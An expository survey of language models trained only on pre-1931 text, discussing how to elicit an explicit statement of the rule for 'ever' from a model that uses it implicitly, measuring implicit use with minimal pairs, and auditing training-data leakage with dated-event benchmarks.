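# Getting language models trained on old text to state concepts they only use, and telling elicitation from supplied answers

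## Old-text models and the gap between using a concept and stating it

English speakers accept "No one has ever been there" and "Everyone who has ever been there remembers the heat", but they reject "Someone has ever been there". The word "any" follows much the same pattern. People writing in English in 1930 followed it as reliably as people do today, although linguists didn't publish the general rule until decades later.

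Roughly, "ever" fits where a claim about a wide group carries over to every narrower group inside it. If no one has been to France, then no one has been to Paris. If everyone who has been to France owns a passport, then everyone who has been to Paris owns one too. "Someone has been to France" supports no such step to Paris, and "ever" sounds wrong there. (Questions such as "Has anyone ever been there?" fit the formula less neatly.)

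A language model is a program that learns to predict text. One trained only on books and newspapers printed before 1931 will probably put "ever" in the right places. This is implicit use, meaning behaviour that follows the rule without stating it. In an explicit statement, the model would set out the rule in words that a reader could apply to new sentences. Elicitation means getting such a statement in a way that depends on what the model learned in training, and not only on the wording of the request. Researchers therefore have to get the statement and also work out where it came from.

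### How a base model continues text

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, the program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), a set of teaching resources, traces this way of modelling language, as weighted distributions over sequences, back through Claude Shannon's measurements of written English around 1950. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the steps:

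P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Researchers usually report the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, which is the text's surprisal in bits. In an invented example, a model gives "ever" a probability of 4% after "No one has" and 0.01% after "Someone has". The surprisals are about 4.6 and 13.3 bits, and the difference of more than eight bits measures the model's implicit use of the rule.

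A base model is trained only to make the texts in its training collection more probable, and has no practice at following instructions or chatting. This training does not reward explanation as such. A novelist of 1930 does not stop to explain where the word "ever" may go in a sentence, and a good imitation of that novelist will not either. The AI researcher Owain Evans makes the general point in *Vintage Large Language Models* that training a base model teaches it to imitate text, not to state truths or propose scientific laws.

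### What a fixed cutoff adds

A modern chatbot may well give a decent answer when asked why "Someone has ever been there" is wrong. That answer is almost worthless as evidence of implicit knowledge, because the web holds plenty of text in which linguists explain the rule. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to be in its training data. If the cutoff holds and falls before anyone wrote the rule down, the model can't be remembering a written answer, so an experiment could settle whether it can state the rule itself. Later text can still get into the training data, though. For example, talkie-1930, the largest model described below, can reproduce some details of the Second World War.

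The name "vintage" for such models comes from Evans's talk, in which he argued that they would be worth building. One use he proposed is backtesting, in which a developer trains a model on text up to 2019, has it forecast events up to 2024, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Another is reinvention, which tests whether a model trained on text up to 1989 can arrive at the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics. He suggested going back as far as 1600, before Newton's laws and probability theory. He also proposed measuring how surprising special relativity or Shakespeare's plays are to a model trained on text that stops just before they appeared. His suggestion closest to elicitation was to test whether such a model can fill in the blanks when someone gives it hints toward the insight.

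Evans acknowledged that the cutoff could not be perfect. Later generations decided which old texts to keep, so the surviving record carries some trace of what they cared about. He also estimated that a modern-sized model would need perhaps 50 trillion words of training data, far more than existing old-text models have had.

### The models that exist

The table lists five historical language models, all trained from scratch on old English text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The figures for talkie-1930 come from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). The others come from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which gives no token count for GPT-1900 or TimeCapsuleLLM. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) links to a post by TimeCapsuleLLM's developer, Hayk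 Grigorian, that mentions a 90-gigabyte dataset, possibly for a different version of the model.

| Model | Parameters | Knowledge cutoff | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens, about 2.6 passes (140 billion in all) |
| Ranke-4B (a family) | 4 billion | several, from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
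| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | no token count |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (version 2) | 1.22 billion | 1875 | no token count |

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said that they were training a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. They do not seem to have released it. Their announcement page still gave this plan on 16 September 2026, and news searches covering August onward found no report of a release, though that is weak evidence that there was none. Papers from September and October 2026 still use or list only the 13-billion-parameter version.

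These models are weak by current standards. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense about everyday situations, Luo and colleagues measured 49.8% for the talkie-1930 base model. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of the parameters, scored 48.8%, and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%. Part of the deficit comes from modern wording in the test. Still, when a historical model fails to explain something, lack of ability is always a possible reason.

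### How wide the gap is

Historical models already show a large distance between what their probabilities reflect and what they write when someone asks.

Luo and colleagues asked several models what various historical events were and what year each happened. The talkie-1930 base model gave the right year and correct further detail for 2.9% of 719 events from before its cutoff. The instruction-tuned version, built on the same base model, did so for 34.5%. Its extra training drew partly on old encyclopedias and other reference works, so it may have learned some facts there. But the twelvefold increase suggests that much of the information was already in the base model and that a direct question was a poor way to elicit it.

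*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 866 questions built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, gives a second comparison. Some of its questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence in a period passage. When the talkie-1930 base model was tested by comparing the probabilities it gave to the real answer and to several wrong ones, it was right 39.5% of the time. When it had to write the missing words itself, it scored 1.5 out of 100. The two scores are on different scales, because only multiple choice gives credit for lucky guesses, and filling a gap in the middle of a passage is awkward for a model built to continue text. Even so, an experimenter who looked only at what the model wrote would conclude that it had learned almost nothing about these passages.

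Talkie-1930's cutoff date shows in its probabilities, but the model does not reliably state it when asked. Levine and colleagues measured the model's surprisal on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and found that it rises for events after 1930. Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked 100 separate runs of talkie "what year is it?", and the median answer was around 1860. David Duvenaud, one of the model's developers, wrote in a post reported in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* that models of this kind cannot yet introspect well enough to work out their own cutoff. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, a study of a Classical Chinese model, holds that no base model can report its cutoff, and that prompting does not separate what a model has learned from how well it follows instructions. An experimenter who asks a model about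 "ever" should expect the same difficulty in getting it to state what it has learned.

### Why a modern model playing 1930 does not do the job

Telling a current chatbot that the year is 1930 would be far cheaper than training a model on old text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how well this imitation works. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. For comparison they used GPT-1914, a small model (774 million parameters) trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. A separate program they had trained to date prose then estimated when each continuation was written.

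The measure was the divergence between the distribution of estimated dates for the continuations and that for real passages, where zero means the two are identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example passage in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, did help. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about two thousand period passages.

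Human readers mistook model-written text for period text less often than the dating program did. The researchers picked 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers made from these passages and tested it only on questions held out of the tuning. Expert readers then saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the one that came from the period.

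| Source of the answer | Times readers took it for the real one |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 15 (10%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 (30%) |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 83 (56%) |

The numbers for prompted models are now out of date. In *Chronologic*, the dating program on average placed text from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September 2026, within about four years of the requested date. On questions that ask for a passage suited to a particular writer and period, Astra scored 71.4 on a scale where authentic answers score about 90, while the instruction-tuned talkie scored 32.9. Underwood and colleagues still found the best models' output recognisable as pastiche, and it tended to exaggerate the features of old prose that look strange now. But a frontier model is probably the better choice for producing convincing period prose on request.

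None of this progress in imitating style helps with elicitation, because a model that perfectly impersonated a 1930 schoolmaster explaining "ever" would still have been trained on the linguists of later decades. In their 2025 experiments, Underwood and colleagues found that as many as 20% of outputs, depending on the model, included a disclaimer that something was not yet known in 1914, which a model can produce only if it has the later knowledge. Citing earlier work, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) write in *Time Machine Experiments* that instructing a model to observe an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove later knowledge, least of all when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

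Fine-tuning on old prose has the same defect, since a few hundred or a few thousand passages change how the model writes but leave most of what it learned in place. Evans considered a cleverer compromise, which was to train a model on everything and label each document with its date, so that a user could ask for answers limited to what was known in 1930. He did not count this as a true vintage model, because later knowledge could still contaminate the answers.

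### Four ways to arrive at a correct explanation

Suppose a model with a 1930 cutoff produces this sentence, invented for illustration: "The word *ever* is admitted wherever that which is affirmed of the whole class must hold equally of each part of it." This is a fair statement of the rule in the language of the period. The model could have come to produce it in four ways.

The model may be recalling a text that stated the rule. This could be a modern linguistics article that was included in the training data because it had the wrong date. It could also be a precursor, in which a forgotten grammarian stated the rule before 1930, and which is a legitimate part of the training data. A precursor may state only part of the rule. For example, a school grammar that told pupils to use "any" in negatives and questions would explain an answer that mentioned negatives and questions, but not the sentence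 above.

The model may just be copying from the prompt, which is the least interesting possibility and probably the easiest to overlook. If the request mentions that the use of "ever" depends on whether a claim carries over to smaller groups, the model only has to rephrase that statement.

Inference from the prompt is different, because the prompt contains evidence for the rule but no statement of it. An experimenter might list twenty sentences and mark each one good or bad. A clever reader with no feel for English at all might find the pattern in such a list. Levine and colleagues have a clean example from another subject. They gave talkie-1930 a few functions in Python, a programming language from decades after its cutoff, and asked for new ones. Shown a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward by five, the model wrote the matching decoder, which differs from the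 encoder's formula by a single character, a minus for a plus. The old training text presumably supplied some general grasp of inverse operations, but it could not have supplied Python. (This case is close to copying, and Levine and colleagues are careful to say that every correct solution was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example.)

The remaining case is elicitation, where the model's statement depends on its having learned where "ever" goes from millions of ordinary sentences. The model need not look inside itself to produce the statement. It might write some good and bad sentences with "ever" and generalise from them. That would still count as elicitation, because the sentences came from its training and not from the experimenter.

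One way to distinguish recall, copying, inference and elicitation is by what would make the answer disappear. A model can't recall a written statement that was never in its training data. It can't copy or infer the answer if the experimenter removes the hints and examples from the prompt. Elicitation fails if the model never learned the pattern, even with the same prompt. Answers will often draw on both sources, such as three example sentences in the prompt and a good deal of prior knowledge, and then it makes sense to ask how much the prior knowledge added.

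### Elicitation and discovery

Much of the interest in historical models is in whether they can make discoveries. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Evans's reinvention tests are similar, as are attempts to lead GPT-1900 to twentieth-century physics.

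Stating the rule for "ever" is a different kind of task from deriving general relativity. No writer of 1911 used general relativity without noticing, so a model would have to build the theory from problems and measurements described in the old texts, and nothing in its earlier behaviour would show that it had partly built the theory. Every competent writer already followed the rule for "ever", and an experimenter can check that the model follows it too before asking for an explanation, since there is nothing to elicit if it doesn't.

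This does not make elicitation easy. Native speakers of English had used "ever" correctly for centuries before anyone described the pattern in general terms, and the linguists who did so had the same intuitions as everybody else. One could fairly call their work a discovery, but the evidence for the pattern is in the learned behaviour of the speaker or the model, whereas the evidence for general relativity is in facts about the world.

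Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that got a historical model to state a concept that writers before the cutoff used but had not stated, and then checked where the statement came from. Two searches could easily have missed one. The closest work they found is a preliminary probe by Luo and colleagues, who asked an instruction-tuned TypewriterLM about words whose meanings shifted during nineteenth-century industrialisation. The model could produce both the older and the industrial senses, but dictionaries of the period could have defined those words in both senses, so recall would explain the result just as well.

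## Choosing a concept and showing that the model uses it

The target concept is the rule or idea that the experimenter wants the model to state, and most ideas make poor targets. People must use the concept in old text often enough for a model to learn it, but no old text may state it in full, because a correct answer could then be recall. The concept must fit in a sentence or two, because existing historical models are too weak to write a long, coherent explanation. It must also predict new cases, so that a reader who knows only the stated rule can sort sentences that nobody has discussed yet.

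These conditions are hard to meet together because when a pattern is common enough for a model to learn, somebody has usually noticed it. By 1930, people had been writing about grammar, logic and money for centuries.

### Why most candidates fail

Agreement between subject and verb ("the keys are", not "the keys is") fails at once, because every school grammar states the rule.

Stress is more promising. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" makes a different claim from "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book", and English speakers used the difference long before linguists worked out a general account in the 1970s and 1980s. But print rarely marks stress, and scanned books often lose their italics. Even in modern models, sentence probabilities reflect the difference imperfectly. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on 282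 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. All 17 gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance, but four of the larger ones did better when Pasternak asked them to choose, some by a wide margin. He explains that models seldom produce emphasis unless something calls for it, which makes the probability of any sentence containing it harder to interpret.

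One candidate concept from reasoning is the step from "some" to "not all". A person who hears that some of the guests have left will normally conclude that others are still there. The linguistic theory of such inferences dates from the 1960s and after, but John Stuart Mill had described this one a century earlier, so his description could be in a model's training text. The inference is also hard to measure, because a hearer can draw the conclusion without it appearing in the text. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probabilities with direct questions on inferences of this kind and found no consistent advantage for either. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) points out that a direct question is the only measure available for some language tasks.

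Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum of money more than one enjoys gaining the same sum, has two problems as a candidate from economics. Characters in old novels presumably behave this way, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the concept only in 1979, but Adam Smith had already stated most of the idea in 1759, when he wrote that we suffer more in falling to a worse situation than we enjoy in rising to a better one. The second problem, which affects economic concepts generally, is that unusual behavior isn't an error. A novelist may well write about a gambler who shrugs off his losses. Grammar gives the experimenter clear violations to test, such as "Someone has ever been there", which is bad English whoever says it.

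### The school version and the general version

Linguists call "ever" and "any" negative polarity items because they need a negative or something like one nearby. A school grammar would give a simpler rule, that they are used in negatives and questions. This rule covers "No one has ever been there" and "Has anyone ever been there?", but it wrongly excludes "Everyone who has ever been there remembers the heat", which is neither a negative nor a question.

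Linguists took decades to do better. Otto Jespersen published a book on negation in English and other languages in 1917. Edward Klima's 1964 paper "Negation in English" grouped negatives with questions, "only" and words such as "doubt" as "affective" expressions. This was a real generalisation, but it left open what the expressions have in common. Gilles Fauconnier connected the pattern to the direction of inference in 1975, and William Ladusaw generalised the idea in his 1979 dissertation, proposing that words such as "any" and "ever" can appear, roughly, where a claim about a set carries over to its subsets.

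The general version appeared about fifty years too late to be in talkie-1930's training data, and even Klima's grouping appeared more than thirty years too late. Jespersen's book and the big dictionaries are old enough that they could be in it, so an experimenter has to search works like these for precursors before relying on the concept.

Ladusaw's condition can be stated exactly using a sentence with a gap in it, written C[ ]. The gap is downward entailing if C[B] guarantees C[A] whenever every A is a B. Every salmon is a fish, so we can test a gap by filling it with "fish", then with "salmon", and checking whether the first sentence guarantees the second.

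"No one ate fish" passes and "Someone ate fish" fails, just as with France and Paris. "Everyone" can do either:

- "Everyone who ate fish fell ill" guarantees "Everyone who ate salmon fell ill".
- "Everyone ate fish" does not guarantee "Everyone ate salmon".

"Everyone who has ever eaten fish fell ill" is good English, but "Everyone has ever eaten fish" is not, which shows that the rule depends on the position of "ever" rather than on a list of words. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) also includes the "if" part of a conditional among the positions that allow "ever", which explains why "If you ever go there, write to me" is acceptable.

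There is some evidence that the rule describes what speakers do. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) cites experiments in which people's judgments about these inferences predicted which sentences with "any" and "ever" they would accept. Earlier work had also used the connection in reverse, starting from a list of negative polarity items to find new downward-entailing expressions in English. *Don't 'have a clue'?* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2010) extended the method to Romanian, for which no such list existed. The rule meets the condition about new cases because it led a program to expressions nobody had listed.

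The rule is still only roughly true. "Ever" is fine in questions, although a question is neither true nor false and so cannot guarantee anything. "Exactly three people have ever climbed it" is acceptable, although "Exactly three people ate fish" does not guarantee "Exactly three people ate salmon". *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (2018) cites "most" as another exception in arguing that no theory yet covered every case. "Only Ann has ever been there" is also acceptable, although "Only Ann ate fish" does not strictly guarantee "Only Ann ate salmon", because Ann may have eaten cod. (Linguists handle this case by assuming that whatever the narrower sentence takes for granted is true, here that Ann ate salmon.) The rule also allows too much if one applies it to all expressions like "ever". "At most two visitors saw anything" is good and "At most two visitors lifted a finger to help"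 is odd, though both pass the fish test.

The rule can still serve as a target, but the experimenter should limit it to "ever" and "any" and decide beforehand which sentences it is meant to cover. A model that treated questions as a separate case would be describing English correctly.

### Measuring implicit use

The obvious measurement is to see whether good sentences are more probable than bad ones. This doesn't work on sentences picked at random, because the probability of a sentence depends on what it says as well as on its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string s as a sum over the messages m that a writer might have meant, and over whether the writer expressed the message grammatically (g = 1) or made an error (g = 0):

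P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

A likely message can outweigh an error. GPT-2 found "The moons emerge" more surprising than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because English writers nearly always mean one moon. The remedy is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, so that one obeys the rule and the other breaks it. If both express nearly the same message, P(m) has little effect on the comparison, and what remains is mostly grammar. The score for a pair is the difference in log-probability:

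Δ = log₂ P(good sentence) − log₂ P(bad sentence)

A positive score means that the model prefers the good sentence.

Pairs for "ever" need a correction. "No one has ever been there" and "Someone has ever been there" begin with words of different frequency and say opposite things. To correct for this, the experimenter can score each sentence again without "ever" and measure how much the word adds to each sentence's surprisal. The surprisals below are invented.

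| Sentence | Without "ever" | With "ever" | Cost of "ever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every man who (ever) bought this house died in it. | 38.0 bits | 40.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| One man who (ever) bought this house died in it. | 36.5 bits | 44.0 bits | 7.5 bits |

The corrected score is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 bits. Adding "ever" therefore reduces the probability of the sentence about one man by a factor 2⁵, or 32, times larger than the factor for the other sentence. Comparing only the two sentences with "ever" would have given 3.5 bits, because the sentence about one man was 1.5 bits more likely without it. Length cancels out because both sentences gain the same word.

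Another way to control for word frequency is to keep every word and move only "ever". For example, "Every man who ever bought this house died in it" is acceptable, but "Every man who bought this house ever died in it" is not.

Memorised phrases are a more serious problem. "Every man who ever" begins several stock expressions ("every man who ever lived"), and a model could prefer the good sentence because it has seen those words together. One check is to train an n-gram model on the same old text. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, so it can learn stock phrases but no grammar that reaches further. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, ran a check of this kind for a test of negative polarity items in 33 languages. On the English pairs, their five-word model scored 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%, and all twelve multilingual models they tested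 scored above 98%. Averaged over all the languages, those models got 94.5% of the pairs that the five-word model had solved and 87.7% of the pairs that it had not. An experimenter should report results separately for the pairs that the n-gram model fails, as they are the better evidence. Putting more words between "every" and "ever" also helps, as in "Every man from the villages below the mill who ever bought this house".

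The word "ever" can also mislead, because a sentence altered to be ungrammatical may have a second, grammatical reading. Reviewers of a small sample from *BLiMPPI* objected to 30% of the English pairs, and Güven and colleagues largely attributed this to such readings. The sample leaned toward pairs on which models had strong preferences, and the researchers then corrected or dropped the faulty ones. The problem is worse with old prose, where "ever" often meant "always", as in "She was ever kind to us." A model of 1930 might accept "Someone has ever been there" as meaning that someone has always been there. The sentences about the house use buying and dying because neither is something a person can always have done.

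### Pairs that tell the two versions apart

A model could score perfectly on "no one" and "someone" while following only the school version. Only sentences for which the two versions give different answers can show that it uses the general version.

| Sentence | School version | General version | English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one ever bought it. | good | good | accept |
| One man ever bought it. | bad | bad | reject |
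| Every man who ever bought it died in it. | bad | good | accept |
| He died before he ever bought it. | bad | good | accept |
| He died after he ever bought it. | bad | bad | reject |
| Exactly three men ever bought it. | bad | bad | accept |

The useful rows are those with "every man who" and "before". Güven and colleagues had to leave out conditionals and comparisons because they are hard to turn into minimal pairs, but "before" and "after" make a natural pair without a negative or a question. "Exactly three" belongs in a separate list because both versions get it wrong.

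Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model prefers the good sentence in 97 of 100 pairs with "no one" and "someone", and in 88 of 100 pairs like those with "every man who" and "before". Then it is using something broader than the school version. If the second figure were 52, about what guessing would give, the school version would describe the model's behaviour well enough, and there would be no point in asking the model for the general rule.

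A historical model has a good chance of passing. Güven and colleagues also tested seven small models, each trained on only 20 million words of a single language, repeated ten times, and all seven ended well above chance. Talkie-1930 was trained on far more text, 260 billion tokens.

Even with a score of 88 out of 100, the model might have learned only a list ("no", "every … who", "before", "if") with no single property behind it. Güven and colleagues describe the 2021 study of monotonicity, in which researchers trained a small classifier on a language model's internal states to tell positions that allow such words from positions that do not. The classifier also worked on kinds of position left out of its training. That is some reason to think that language models learn a common property, though nobody seems to have repeated the test on a historical model. Until someone does, the experimenter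 can include rare expressions that pass the fish test, such as "at most four of the", which are unlikely to be on a memorised list.

### When a model's answers contradict its probabilities

It would be simpler to show the model both sentences and ask which is better English. Researchers have argued about this method since Hu and Levy (2023) compared it with measuring the sentences' probabilities directly, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. In one task they compared the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They then put both sentences into a prompt, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

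Direct measurement did as well as questioning the model, or better, in almost every comparison. The two methods also agreed less the further the question was from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because the question also tests whether the model can apply what it has learned to a sentence in the prompt and report the result. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues later gave the extreme case of a model that had never seen the word "grammatical", which could know as much grammar as any other model and still be unable to answer a question that used the word.

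Later work has qualified this result for strong models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when measured by probability, while those with 70 billion or more did better when answering questions. Pasternak found a similar trend in newer models, but no sharp threshold. On the sentences with stress, the best result, 95.3% correct, came from a 31-billion-parameter model asked to choose between two sentences. Asking for a yes or no on one sentence at a time worked much less well. Hu and Levy's ranking of the two methods therefore no longer holds in general, but their warning about negative results still applies to small models. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and is weak for its size, so probabilities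 are the safer measure of what it has learned.

The two methods can also disagree when both are accurate. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between them at about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then tested for introspection. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one with the same training but a different random start. They found no such advantage. Pasternak notes that this is a null result and suggests that a model may use partly different knowledge when it reads a sentence and when it produces one, much as people understand more than they say.

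A good score on minimal pairs shows that the model has learned the pattern, but a correct explanation elicited later might draw on something else, such as partly memorized grammar books.

### What Chronologic shows about talkie-1930

The *Chronologic* benchmark of September 2026 has the fullest comparison of the two kinds of evidence for a historical model. Besides the missing phrases and sentences described earlier, Underwood and colleagues tested talkie-1930 on two other types of question. They scored these both by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers and by having another language model compare talkie-1930's written answers with the real ones.

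| Type of question | Base model, by probability (% right) | Base model, writing (0–100) | Tuned model, by probability (% right) | Tuned model, writing (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing phrases and sentences | 39.5 | 1.5 | 37.4 | 6.3 |
| Passages to suit a writer and period | 24.9 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 20.3 | 25.1 | 22.6 |

When answers were scored by probability, the talkie-1930 base model ranked first among the seven open models compared on all three types of question. A version of talkie with the same number of parameters, trained on modern web text, got only 18.2% of the missing phrases and sentences right. The ranking reversed when models wrote their answers freely, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 on missing phrases and sentences and 96.1 on knowledge and inference.

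Some of talkie's lead when answers are scored by probability comes from style. The answers are often long, and Underwood and colleagues point out that a modern model can score below chance because it assigns modern wording a higher probability than the authentic text. Minimal pairs are meant to remove this confusion of message and form. Modern reasoning models also wrote poor answers, but in those cases they could still pick the real answer over their own between 71% and 84% of the time, so recognising a good answer seems to be easier than producing one.

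Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests, improved the writing in every row, though only slightly on knowledge questions, where it also lowered the probability score from 44.0% to 25.1%. The tuned model may therefore have lost some of what the base model learned, so an experimenter who plans to ask it about "ever" should run the minimal pairs on both models.

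## Checking that the model never read the explanation

A model that passes the tests with "every man who" and "before" has learned where "ever" goes, but if it then explains the rule, it may be repeating something it read. That text could be a precursor, or it could come from training leakage, which includes text from after the cutoff and any influence modern models had on the training. An experimenter can remove leaked text or switch to another model, but if the text is a precursor, the experimenter has to choose a different target.

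### How later text gets in

Nobody can read 260 billion tokens, so people who build historical models select documents by their recorded dates, and some of those dates are wrong. Liu's first attempt at a Classical Chinese model was supposed to stop at 1840. The source collections had no publication dates, so a program dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting corpus contained very little text from the two centuries before 1840 and thousands of references to the decades after it.

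Journals cause a less obvious error. A library catalogue may date a journal by the year the series began, so every later volume passes the filter. Luo and colleagues found this in the Harvard Library collection that makes up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text. Their model, with its 1913 cutoff, stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic on 27 November 1918. They identify a volume of *Mineral resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882, as a potential source, though the match is loose because the passage there gives the date as 18 October. An earlier version of the model gave a fluent account of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for which they identify a potential source in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, started in 1789.

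Both series are US government publications, which carry no copyright, so a public-domain collection can include recent volumes. The risk is probably somewhat smaller for grammar. The journal *Language* began in 1925 and later published articles on "any", and the same mistake could admit them to a corpus with a 1930 cutoff, but copyright has probably kept most of the later volumes out of the scanned collections.

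Copies of old texts can also contain modern writing, such as the editorial introductions and footnotes that Levine and colleagues mention. For example, a 2025 edition of Jespersen's 1917 book, *Negation in English and other languages*, adds a new introduction on its significance for current research. If a collector filed that edition under 1917, the corpus would include the kind of modern commentary it needs to exclude. Project Gutenberg's copy of Grote's Victorian *Review of the Work of Mr John Stuart Mill* opens with a modern licence and a 2004 release date. These additions do no harm to an experiment on "ever", but they show how routinely old and modern text are mixed.

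Errors can also come from the software that turns scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer transcription programs, built on models that read images and write text, are more accurate, but they sometimes inserted modern facts into the old pages, so Levine and colleagues are developing their own transcription system.

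Levine and colleagues had also trained a classifier to recognise documents with word sequences that look out of place before 1931, and used it to filter the corpus, but it missed some of these documents. When a user asked who was president in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, though it dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935 instead of 1933. They noticed this in an earlier version with 7 billion parameters. The released version also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

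Later knowledge can influence a corpus even when every page in it is old. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) gives the example of financial news collected only for firms that survived to a later date. A model trained on that news would learn something about survival that no reader at the time could have known. This matters little for "ever", because nobody chose which old novels to keep by how they used the word. It would matter if someone chose old grammars for the corpus because modern linguists admire them.

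### Measuring surprisal on dated events

Builders of historical models usually use historical events to check a model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark for this, HISTORY-EVENT, from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 listed in Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They then ran two audits on it.

One audit measures surprisal. The model receives a short opening that asks what it thinks of the following event, then the description of the event and the phrase "This took place in" with the year. Only the description and the year phrase count toward the score, which is

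BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

BPB stands for bits per byte. NLL is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the scored text, summed over the tokens. Dividing NLL by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Dividing by the text's length in bytes then lets us compare descriptions of different lengths and models that split text into different tokens. For example, a hypothetical 90-byte description with an NLL of 87 would score 87 / (0.693 × 90), or about 1.39 bits per byte.

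For the talkie-1930 base model, the average was 1.14 for events up to its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. For TypewriterLM, it rose from 1.24 to 1.60. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on recent text, it stayed roughly flat over the same centuries.

The rise is good evidence that these models have not read modern text in bulk, but a small leak would barely change an average over a thousand events. If 1% of the later events had leaked into talkie's corpus so thoroughly that their surprisal fell to the level of the earlier ones, the average would drop by 1% of 0.47, or about 0.005 bits per byte, which is too small to notice.

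### Testing recall of events

The recall audit looks at single answers. Luo and colleagues turned each event into a question that asks the model to explain the event and give its year. They dropped the descriptions that contained a year, which left 2,148, and then kept the 1,744 for which Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, gave the right year and showed knowledge of the event. Every historical model answered these 1,744 questions, and Gemini graded the answers by two standards. A strict pass requires the correct year and correct information beyond what the question gave, while a relaxed pass requires only the extra information. Either kind of pass counts as leakage if the event happened after the cutoff.

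| Model | Questions on later events | Strict passes | Relaxed passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1,025 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie-1930, tuned | 1,025 | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1,168 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 1,168 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the smaller set | 1,168 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 1,246 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1,350 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

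The 0.1% rate is one answer and the 0.9% rate is about nine. Some relaxed passes may be lucky guesses, because a model that has just read a description can often add a plausible detail that happens to be true.

TimeCapsuleLLM has the cleanest record, with no strict passes on events after its cutoff, but it got none on events before its cutoff either. Its record is therefore also the least informative, since it would have looked clean whatever was in its corpus. Luo and colleagues point out that a leakage test of this kind only works on a model that can recall the events it was supposed to read about.

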